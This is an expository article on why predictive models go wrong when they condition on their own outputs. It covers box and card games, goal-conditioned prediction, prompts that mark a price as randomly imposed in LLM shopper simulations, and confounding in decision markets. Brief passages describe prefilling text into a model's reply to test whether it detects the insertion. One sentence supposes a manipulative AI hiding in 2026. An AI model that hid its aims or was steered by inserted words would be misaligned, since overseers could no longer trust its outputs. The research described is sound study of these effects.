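Researchers can also ask a model to forecast a treatment effect directly, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results. For 862 effects from 21 papers that came out after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, the model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. A plan for a randomised trial specifies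 that chance will assign the treatment, so conditioning on it gives no evidence that the two groups contain different kinds of people. This may partly explain the forecasts' accuracy, but Vivalt's trials differ from those in the simulation studies, so the results can't show how much of the accuracy comes from avoiding drift.

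## What happens when a predictor reads its own output as evidence?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and it conditions on the tokens it has already written just as it conditions on the prompt. If it guesses at a fact it never observed, it can then treat the guess as evidence for that fact, because people who state such facts usually have some reason to. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their invented example, a customer keeps telling a fast-food chatbot that the menu has tacos, and the chatbot keeps going back to the cheeseburgers it made up.

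The predictor is like the regulator in the store example. A word it picked at random is not evidence about the facts, just as a price the regulator imposed is not evidence about the kind of store.

### A prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A predictor trains on records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

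The predictor forecasts the expert very well. Before the expert moves, the predictor gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the predictor predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the predictor plays in the expert's place. It samples a move from its own forecast, which amounts to flipping a coin, and gets box 1. If it conditions on this move as it did on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

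P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

P(win | open 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have been just as certain about box 2. The mistake is in the factors 1 and 0 in the first line, which are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. But the expert didn't make this move. The coin did, and it picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. With 0.5 in both places, the factor cancels:

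P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

P(win | do(open 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The do-operator removes only the term P(action | hidden fact) from the calculation, so the predictor should still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues make the same point when they say that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

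The problem disappears if the predictor can see where the prize is, because its move then adds no information about the location, just as the price adds none about a store already known to be upmarket. Partial information also helps. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations are highly informative about the hidden fact, and large when they are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

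If causation ran the other way, and the host put the prize in the player's box only after the player chose it, opening box 1 would guarantee a win.

### Why failure doesn't correct the mistake

A longer game can test whether a few bad outcomes correct a player's delusion. Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The researchers simulated an imitator that doesn't know which arm is best, computing its probabilities exactly instead of training a network, and ran three games of twenty rounds with each method.

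When the imitator conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three games. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early on and chose the best one in 14 of the 15 final pulls across the three games.

Three games is a small sample, but we can work out why this happens. Each arm starts with a 0.2 probability of being the best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so an imitator that reads its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds by six. If the pull then loses, the odds fall only by a factor of three, because a bad arm fails 75% of the time and the best arm 25%. One losing pull therefore raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.33. An imitator that didn't treat its own pull as evidence would have lowered it to 0.08. The deluded imitator can keep losing on the same arm and become more confident in it each time.

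### Factual and counterfactual error signals

Ortega and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the training. The learner first assigns probabilities to the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own and takes it. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done, and the learner incurs the usual loss of −log p for its forecast of that action. Ortega and colleagues call this signal counterfactual because the expert's action never happens. The world then responds to the learner's action, and the same loss on the learner's prediction of that response provides the factual signal.

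In the box game, the learner picks a box without knowing where the prize is, so it finds a frog half the time. Its factual penalty is therefore smallest when it predicts a prize with probability 0.5. The learner is still an ordinary predictor, but because its actions never depended on the hidden fact, it learns the interventional answer without any adjustment, as with the coin-flip prices. This is a special case of training on data from interventions. The paper proves that the method works in general if the learner is flexible enough to represent the right answer. However, the paper reports no network trained this way, and its only experiment is the slot machine.

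Suppose the player may open a second box after finding a frog. The expert can say which box it would open now only if it knows where the prize is. Records of past games can't replace the expert, because an expert who is never wrong never finds a frog, so its records contain no example of what to do next. More varied records don't solve the problem, because once the learner acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of that record no longer shows how the world would respond. The trainer could switch to a record that begins with the learner's action, but the prize may have been in a different box in that game. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from records alone as an open problem.

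Language models mostly train on records of this kind. The person who wrote a web page knew things that aren't on it, and nobody can ask what they would have written after the model wrote a false sentence. In conversation, any word could also come from either the user or the model, and the same word needs different treatment depending on who wrote it, so a learner has to be taught both versions. For three symbols with two possible values each, that makes 64 possible histories instead of 8.

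### A trader, an author and three cards

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the box game in which an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always profits. A model trained on the trades but not on the trader's information will buy or sell at random, predict a profit either way, and lose money half the time.

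Their example for language models is a question about a research paper. The model is unsure who wrote it and happens to pick the name "Maxwell". The text now contains a claim that Maxwell is the author, and the model goes on to treat it as true. Suppose the model had given Maxwell a probability of 5%. If people who name a paper's author are nearly always right, that probability jumps to nearly 100% once the name is on the page, even though the model has no new evidence about who wrote the paper.

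Douglas and colleagues also describe a related fault, in which the confounder is the player's skill instead of a fact about the world. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses.

A model trains on players who choose at random, and a user then asks it for the moves of a winner. The probability that a random player starts with a diamond and wins is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, since the next two cards must also be diamonds. The probability of starting with a heart and winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So

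P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

P(heart first | win) = (1/4) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 2/3

The model is more likely to make the worse first move, even though its statistics about the players are perfect. If it started with a diamond, conditioning on a win would make it play the other two as well. But its first move is based on how random players would have continued, not how the model would. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence, and they expect it to make simulated agents too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

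### Asking for a high score

The card game is an example of goal-conditioned prediction, where a model receives the desired result and predicts the actions that led to it. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, plays games this way. Ortega and colleagues object that the user's choice of goal is an action, so the model shouldn't treat it as evidence about the task. If it does, it treats a request for a high score as evidence that somebody got one, and people often get high scores because they were lucky or the task was easy.

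An invented example shows how bad this can be. Mountain guides work on clear days and icy days, which are equally common, and they know the conditions. On clear days they take the short route and always reach the summit. On icy days they take the long route and get there a quarter of the time. A model trains on records of routes and results that leave out the conditions, and a climber asks it for a trip that reaches the summit. It infers

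P(clear | summit) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

and so recommends the short route 80% of the time. But asking for success doesn't melt any ice. Let the short route be impassable on icy days, and let the long route succeed on 90% of clear days. Then the short route works on 50% of all days and the long one on 57.5%. A climber who takes the model's advice reaches the summit 51.5% of the time. Choosing between the routes with a coin would give 53.75%, so asking for success has made success less likely.

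Luck provides a simpler example. Imagine a game that offers a choice between 60 points for certain and a gamble that pays 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a score of 100 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 100 will always gamble and will average 10 points.

### Retraining on the model's own results

Douglas and colleagues show that both faults can go away if the model acts, records what really happens, and trains on those records. For a hidden fact, this works for the same reason as in the box game. The model's actions in the new records don't depend on the fact, so plain frequencies give the interventional answer. Unlike the remedy by Ortega and colleagues, retraining doesn't need an expert, but it does need real feedback, with the hidden fact set independently of the model's action. A model that trained on its own claims about Maxwell, without anyone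 checking who wrote the paper, would only assign them a higher probability. Ortega and colleagues warn of this problem if model output ends up in the web text that later models learn from.

For predictor-policy incoherence, the researchers prove that a model becomes optimal in the limit if it repeatedly conditions on winning and then trains on the result. In the simplest case, with a single move, each round multiplies the probability of a move by its chance of winning and rescales. After k rounds, the ratio between two moves has changed by the ratio of their winning chances to the power k, so the worse move dies out. For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move. Applying the rule to the card game gives:

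| Rounds of conditioning on a win | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The proof assumes a game with finitely many states, moves and turns, in which the player can see the current state. The only reward is a win or a loss at the end. Every move must start with a nonzero probability, and each round must reproduce the new probabilities exactly. In practice, a good move that is rare enough may never appear in a finite sample, and later rounds can't recover it.

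Convergence can also be slow. The climbing model would need about ten rounds just to give the better route the same probability as the worse one, because their success rates are so close. The model asked for 100 points would keep gambling forever. The proof doesn't cover that model because its score can be 0, 60 or 100, rather than just a win or a loss.

The experiments used small transformers. In one, the model had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, and the experts in the training data knew the whole code. Since experts flip only the switches that need it, a model trained on their games predicts that the lock will open once it has flipped the uncertain switches. The gap between this prediction and the correct probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures.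 But its success rate hardly rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the change was mostly that it stopped predicting success. Learning from the experts first still helped, since a model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

In the other experiment, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Its score when it moved second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had retrained only on games where it moved first. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, which is consistent with the proof, because the proof shows only that it falls in the limit. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work. They suggest that developers could keep these faults on purpose to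 limit what a simulated agent can do.

### Do language models trust their own answers?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models still give too much weight to their own earlier words, even though developers now routinely train them on the results of the models' own actions. The experiments also suggest that the cause is not always the one proposed in the theory.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and then let it reconsider. They showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. Its own answer contains no new information about the city, so seeing it should make no difference, but the model changed its mind in 13.1% of trials where the answer was visible and 32.5% of those where it was hidden. Seeing the answer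 also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Although this effect resembles self-delusion, it vanished in a follow-up test when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. A predictor that simply read the answer as evidence should have trusted the other model's answer at least as much, because a second opinion is new information. Kumaran and colleagues conclude instead that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. The model also wasn't copying blindly, because when the researchers attributed a wrong answer to it on questions so easy that it is always right, it replaced that answer about three-quarters of the time.

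Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how mistakes in a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In each turn, the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and scored each new addition separately, so that a wrong total carried over from earlier didn't count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. This happened even with models of over 200 billion parameters, which had no trouble with a long but correct history.

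All the numbers the model needed were in its context, so no fact about the world was hidden from it. It may have inferred what kind of author it was imitating, since a page full of wrong sums usually comes from someone who is bad at sums. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". This case is closer to the card game than to the boxes.

Models from the Qwen3 family that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models toward getting the task right and away from producing the likeliest continuation. Or the models may do better because their input at each turn excludes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier answers also helped models that don't reason first, while telling them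 to check their work didn't completely solve the problem.

But reasoning is also text that the model writes and then reads. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added one sentence to a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid, claiming that a second look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct. The model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was 0.95 or above. When it switched, it was acting on an observation that never took place.

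### Words placed in a model's reply

A model would need to identify which words are its own before it could treat them as interventions. The layout of a conversation usually shows this, but developers can insert text at the start of a model's reply and have the model continue it, which is called prefilling. A model that relies only on the layout would mistake the inserted text for its own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic on the company's own Claude models. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the answer an accident.

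The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test this, Lindsey took the pattern of internal activity that represents bread and added it to the model's activity before the forced word. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and even made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect, so the model seems to check a record of what it was about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

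In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice inserted text in less odd cases. They picked harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text into its reply that argued for the other side. When asked whether someone had inserted part of its reply, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never reported one when there was none. It often returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model noticed the insertion, while its return to its usual preference depended more on whether the inserted opinion was unfamiliar.

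A model's probabilities can also show that it recognizes its own text, even when nobody asks whether it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B read answers that it and four other models had written to the same questions. The version trained as an assistant was much less uncertain about the next token when the text was its own, while the version with only pre-training showed no such difference. Across models, the effect was absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion. In another model, the effect first appeared when developers trained the model on example replies, and later stages of post-training strengthened it.

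These findings show that some models have the information they need to avoid self-delusion, but not that they use it for that purpose. A model that treated its guess about Maxwell as an intervention would stay just as unsure about the author after writing the name. We can't tell whether a model does this from lower uncertainty about the next word or a correct answer about who wrote "bread". None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

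### How many false statements does this explain?

Douglas and colleagues, following Ortega and colleagues, suggest that self-delusion partly explains why language models confidently state false things. It can't be the whole explanation, because it begins only once there is something false on the page, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote "Maxwell" in the first place.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes that first step to how developers train and test models. A pre-trained model can't tell some facts from plausible falsehoods using its training data, so it will get some of them wrong. Most tests then reward a lucky guess and give nothing for admitting uncertainty, so later training doesn't remove the habit of guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) surveys other research, which points to failures to recall learned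 facts and a tendency to follow what was common in the training data instead of what the prompt says.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how much the later steps add. The study checked the factual claims in long answers from the Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. This ratio rose with model size, reaching 1.71 at 8 billion parameters, while the share of claims that were false after a true one fell from 74% to 29%.

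For the 8-billion-parameter model, about half of the claims that follow a false one are also false (0.29 × 1.71 ≈ 0.50). If these rates held throughout an answer, about 37% of all claims would be false, compared with 29% if errors never led to further errors. By this estimate, earlier errors account for roughly a fifth of this model's false claims and about 6% of the smallest model's.

Even a fifth may be too high, because false claims also cluster in the harder parts of a subject. Chakrabarti's main control was to look only at answers that contained both true and false claims, which removes only some of this effect. In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to make certain words less likely after a first error, and this cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. That is evidence that errors can be stopped from spreading, but the stronger model may also have added knowledge that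 the weaker one lacked.

The larger models in the study got worse faster over the course of an answer, but they were not less reliable overall, as its title might suggest. On one set of questions, the share of false claims from the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The smallest model's share rose by only 14%, but from 63% to about 72%.

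## Can a question be worded so that the change counts as imposed?

In the box game, the predictor went wrong because the records included which box was open but not how it was chosen. If they had also included whether the choice was made by an expert or by coin flip, and the training data had contained both kinds of record, plain conditioning would have been enough. A user might fix a prompt in the same way, by stating that the change came from outside.

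### Imposed as a fact to condition on

The philosopher Franz Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, gives the general argument. Learning that X = x has been made true is stronger information than learning that X = x is true, because it also rules out the usual explanation for X. Huber argues that an intervention is ordinary conditioning on this stronger information. With C for the direct causes of X, the result is

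P(Y | X has been made x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c)

which is the adjustment formula again.

In the store example, we can add a switch to the graph, with an arrow from it to the price. When the switch is off, stores choose their own prices. When it is on, every store has to charge the high price, so a high price is equally likely in both kinds of store:

P(upmarket | high, on) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

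A predictor that conditions on the high price and on the switch being on therefore gives the interventional answer of 0.35. With the switch off, it gives 0.50.

This only works if the switch is independent of the kind of store. Suppose a regulator imposes the high price on 30% of upmarket stores and 10% of discount stores. A store with an imposed price is then upmarket with probability 0.75, and the chance of a purchase is 0.475. The predictor also needs information about what normally causes what. Huber shows in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that without any causal assumptions, "is true" and "has been made true" carry the same information.

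The prompt also has to make the predictor confident that somebody imposed the price. If the wording makes it only 60% confident, its answer should be 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.41. "Suppose the price were high" doesn't mention the switch, and since stores set nearly all prices themselves, a predictor will assign most of its probability to the switch being off.

### Forty products at eleven prices

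The November 2025 version of *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* tests what happens when researchers do mention it. Gui and Toubia chose a top-selling product in each of 40 grocery categories and gave it 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played a customer and decided whether to buy, 50 times for each product and price. For comparison, 991 people from a sample chosen to represent the US population answered the same kind of question about all 40 products, each at a randomly drawn price. (The researchers had recruited 1,000 and excluded nine under rules they had fixed in advance.)

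The model first filled in blanks about the shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, it gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a rival brand, and a later expiry date. These guesses make sense for ordinary shops, where a store that charges more for one cola probably charges more for the other, but not for an experiment that sets prices at random.

The demand curves differed too. As the price rose, the human participants bought less often, while the simulated customers bought more often at first and then less often. This upside-down U remained when the researchers left out the price of zero. Back inference could explain the rising part, because a high price is less of a deterrent if the customer paid a lot last time and the rival brand is expensive. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the model might instead have misjudged how people react to very low prices.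 The difficulty of the task is an unlikely explanation. A customer doesn't have to anticipate what anyone else will do, which is why *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reuses the experiment as its simple benchmark.

### One prompt for two questions

Gui and Toubia blame ambiguous prompts. They define a prompting strategy as a rule that turns each question into a prompt, and call it ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. "The product is priced at $8. Would you buy it?" could be about customers in shops that happen to charge $8, or about customers for whom an experimenter has set the price to $8. In the store example, the correct answers to these two questions are 0.50 and 0.35. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must get at least one of them wrong,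 no matter how capable it is.

The proof doesn't determine which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect it to answer the observational one, since most training data comes from observation. A model could instead learn that people who type such prompts usually mean the interventional question, but it would then give the wrong answer to anyone who was asking about shops that charge $8.

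Adding detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In one example, a customer who has recently read an article about sugar and health sees regular Coke at $4.99, with its sugar content on display and a soda tax. The experimenter might have varied the price, the article or the sugar information. Having read the article suggests that customers already care about their health if they found it themselves, but not if a researcher handed it to them.

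### When shoppers fixate on the added facts

The usual remedy for a confounder is to hold it fixed, which in a prompt means stating it. Gui and Toubia tried this with Coca-Cola and 500 simulated customers. They gave each customer a description and set a rival brand's price at $8.26, Coke's regular price. The demand curve became a step, with customers buying Coke if and only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers often don't check the other price, and many prefer one brand. Gui and Toubia call the simulated customers' behavior focalism, or giving too much weight to whatever the question mentions.

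They also added facts a few at a time, using a panel of people who had taken the same pricing survey and answered many other questions. The error here is the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities.

| Facts in each description | What the latest step added | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics and political views | 0.225 |
| 15 | How easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
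| 18 | Patience and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Shopping habits, minimalism and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

One well-chosen fact more than halved the error, but most of this gain was gone after all the facts had been added. Focalism is a plausible reason, especially since the later facts were scores and percentiles that shoppers don't consider in a store. But the researchers report only one order of adding the facts, so we can't tell how much each would have increased the error on its own.

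### Telling the model that the price is random

Researchers usually hide an experiment's design from human participants so that it doesn't influence their behaviour. Most simulations copy this practice, called blinding, but Gui and Toubia argue that they should drop it. Their unblinded prompt instructs the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's survey answer. It specifies that the price is drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know about the draw. This gives the model the information that the price is imposed while keeping the simulated customer blind.

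This reduced the error by between 1% and over 60% for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including reasoning models. For GPT-4o-mini, the error in the later fine-tuning comparison fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both errors are large, since always answering "one half" would never give an error above 0.5.

The random draw may not explain all of the improvement. The new prompt also changed the model's role from customer to expert, mentioned a survey and gave the range of prices, from which the model could work out whether a price was high or low. A control prompt with the same expert, survey and range, but with prices chosen by the shops, would separate these effects from that of the random draw. Asking the model again what the customer paid last time would also help. If that figure still rose with the current price, the model would still be treating the price as evidence.

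### Fine-tuning with and without the design

Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, training it further on the human answers. They sorted the products into four groups, such as drinks and household supplies, trained on three and tested on the fourth. They described the random prices in the training prompts in some runs but not in others, and varied the test prompts in the same way. They also repeated the exercise with 10,000 Amazon purchase records mixed in, which were misleading because they included no cases where a customer decided not to buy.

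| Training | Error if the test prompt omits the design | Error if the test prompt describes it |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design omitted | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design omitted | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, survey design described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement came from the human data. This makes sense because the prices in the survey were set at random, so its plain frequencies already give the interventional answer. Describing the design in both training and testing reduced the error by about another 15%, from 0.134 to 0.113.

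The description mattered more once the Amazon records were added to the training data. Without it, the error rose to 0.233, presumably because the model couldn't tell which kind of data a question was about. The description can't have worked only as a label for the survey data, a job any distinctive phrase could have done, because the model that trained on mixed data without ever seeing it still had an error of only 0.126 when the test prompt included it. But the unfamiliar prompt may simply have kept that model from falling back on what it had learned from the Amazon records, in which every customer buys.

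Even a model fine-tuned on random prices has to infer which prices are random. Gui and Toubia imagine training data in which Coke's price was random and Pepsi's was fixed. A model could learn from this data that prices carry no information about a shop. It could then make the opposite mistake when a user asks about a shop that chose its own price for Pepsi, by treating that price as uninformative.

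### Writing the background first

A user can also keep the change out of sight until the background exists. Gui and Toubia did this for the simulated customers in their Coca-Cola test. For each product, the model filled in a customer's age, income, household and so on while the price was still blank, and it did so 500 times. The researchers then inserted a price, kept the 500 customers as they were, and averaged their decisions. With z₁ to z_N for the backgrounds, which the model draws from P(z) before it sees x, the calculation is

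P(Y | do(x)) ≈ (1/N) × Σ P(Y | x, zᵢ)

This is adjustment with a sample of backgrounds in place of their exact distribution. In the store example, about 250 of 500 backgrounds will be upmarket stores and 250 discount stores, and the high price gives

(250 × 0.6 + 250 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.35

The low price gives 0.55. It helps to use the same backgrounds for both prices. If 260 of the stores happened to be upmarket, the two answers would be 0.360 and 0.556, but the difference between them would hardly change.

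For the 40 products, this method brought the simulated demand curve closer to the human one but did not fully correct it, possibly because the backgrounds described the customers but not the shops or their other prices. The stated price was then still evidence about those. In the store example, the answer would still be 0.50 if the backgrounds listed only the shoppers' ages and age had nothing to do with the kind of store. The repair by Lin and colleagues, which fills in the simulated person first, relies on the same principle.

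The method also fails if the model reinterprets the background once it reads the change. Suppose the model trusts each description of a store only 90%. A background that describes a discount store leaves a 10% chance that the store is really upmarket, and a high price then raises this to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

For a store described as upmarket, the probability that it is upmarket rises from 0.90 to about 0.97. The purchase probabilities become 0.25 and 0.59, which average 0.42, almost halfway back to the conditional answer. A user could detect this by stating the price and then asking what kind of store it is. The average probability of an upmarket store would be 0.64 instead of 0.50.

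It is harder to make a change count as imposed when the prompt is a whole history. A user could have the model write many accounts of the world up to the end of 2026, add a halt to AI development to each, and let the model continue. But if nothing in an account leads up to the halt, the model may treat the halt as evidence that the account left something out. For example, an ordinary newspaper history wouldn't mention a manipulative AI hiding in 2026, so the halt would remain evidence for one however long the history was.

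### Causes that are nearly accidental

A prompt can name a cause for the change that reveals very little. Politics doesn't influence the sun, so a catastrophic solar flare is no evidence about governments. In the earlier example with invented numbers, observing a halt to AI development with no stated cause raised the probability that governments already took the risks seriously from 0.20 to 0.71. If a flare destroys the chip factories and makes the halt certain, that probability should stay close to 0.20.

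It won't stay there exactly. How much damage a flare does depends on how well people have protected their power grids and factories, so the destruction is evidence about them even though the flare isn't. The length of the halt is evidence too. Suppose that AI development stays halted for ten years with probability 0.9 if governments take the risks seriously and 0.6 if they don't. A prompt that mentions a ten-year halt then gives

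P(serious | flare, ten-year halt) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

This is still much better than 0.71. But such a flare is rare, which makes fiction and forgery better explanations for the text. The answer also describes a world with all the other damage from the flare. A good accidental cause should therefore be fairly common and have few effects besides the change itself. For a price, the cause might be a typing error that doubled it in one shop's computer for a day. Badly run shops probably make more of these errors, but the error is much weaker evidence about a shop than a price its owner chose.

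### What decision markets get wrong

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same problem for markets that forecast the results of decisions. In *My Best Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) dates his first post on these decision markets to 25 April 1996. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a company's share price, on the condition that the company dismisses its chief executive. If it doesn't, they get their money back. A second market covers the case where the executive stays. The difference between the two prices is supposed to show whether a dismissal would help. Under futarchy, Hanson's name for government by such markets, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and speculators would estimate which policies raise it.

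These prices estimate P(outcome | decision), as Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, already indicated. The slides list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In 2015, the post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described a society that follows its markets and makes the wrong decision because of a confounder. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the argument in June 2025, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, with an imagined case about Tesla. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and might damage the company to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true. Traders may then expect a lower share price after a dismissal, even though they think the dismissal itself would raise it.

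Dynomight argues that this problem can remain even if the market makes the decision, using an example with two coins. Coin A has a 0.6 chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders put the probability that this side is heads at 0.59. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get a refund. A should have the higher price. But if traders are sure to discover which side B lands on before the market closes, a buyer of B either wins $1 or gets a refund, so the contract is worth almost $1. Another blogger, Bolton Bailey, ran a real market in which this information about B came out 24 hours before the close. People bid B far above A until then, though the prices were right by the end.

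Dynomight then described a version in which the error can last until the decision. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market settles immediately and an equal chance that B's nature becomes known. If x is the price of B, a buyer expects to gain 0.59 − x in the first case and 0.59 × (1 − x) in the second. These add up to zero at x ≈ 0.74, so B trades well above A and the market may flip the worse coin.

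Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that it would be a mistake to rely on these prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. His remedies are to announce when the decision will be made just beforehand and to let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, there could be a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. Hanson thinks this is feasible. Dynomight had asked him what assumptions would make prices match P(A | do(B)), and he replied only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional.

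A commenter on Dynomight's post pointed out that a market could rank the best option first and still badly overprice another. In the commenter's example, traders bet on cancer treatments, one of which is to cut off the left leg. That is nearly always a bad idea, but there is a 1% chance that test results will show it to be the best option. Traders can bid up its price at little risk, since it probably won't be chosen and they will get a refund. If the price rose so high that the leg might really be cut off, they would sell. Prices are therefore least reliable for options that nobody expects to be chosen, which matters here because counterfactual prompts are usually about options that nobody chose.

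*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* classes decision markets as a form of evidential decision theory, which favours acts that correlate with good outcomes. Huber's argument suggests that this need not be a fatal flaw. He notes that a decision maker's total evidence often includes the fact that she brings about the act herself, and an evidential theory that uses this fact agrees with a causal one. Traders would need the same kind of evidence about how the decision is made.

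### Rolling dice for real

A random choice provides evidence that the change was imposed. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, describes a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one, which happens only one time in 36, flips a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders can bet on what happens given two ones and a change, or two ones and no change. The coin flip reveals nothing about what the decision maker knows, so the difference between the prices is the effect of the change.

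Hanson also suggests a milder rule: randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone through. He says this should ensure good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. If 40 of 100 proposals would pass, the rule rejects two of them, while the other 60 fail for ordinary reasons. A bet conditional on rejection alone would mostly be about those 60.

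Randomizing the decision also removes an incentive to make false forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market probability of finishing on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's figure below 70% with false forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honest forecasts if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They divide the score for each option by the probability of choosing it. If the manager hires A with probability 0.01, a correct forecast about A earns 100 times the usual score, so on average the expert gains nothing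 by changing who gets the job.

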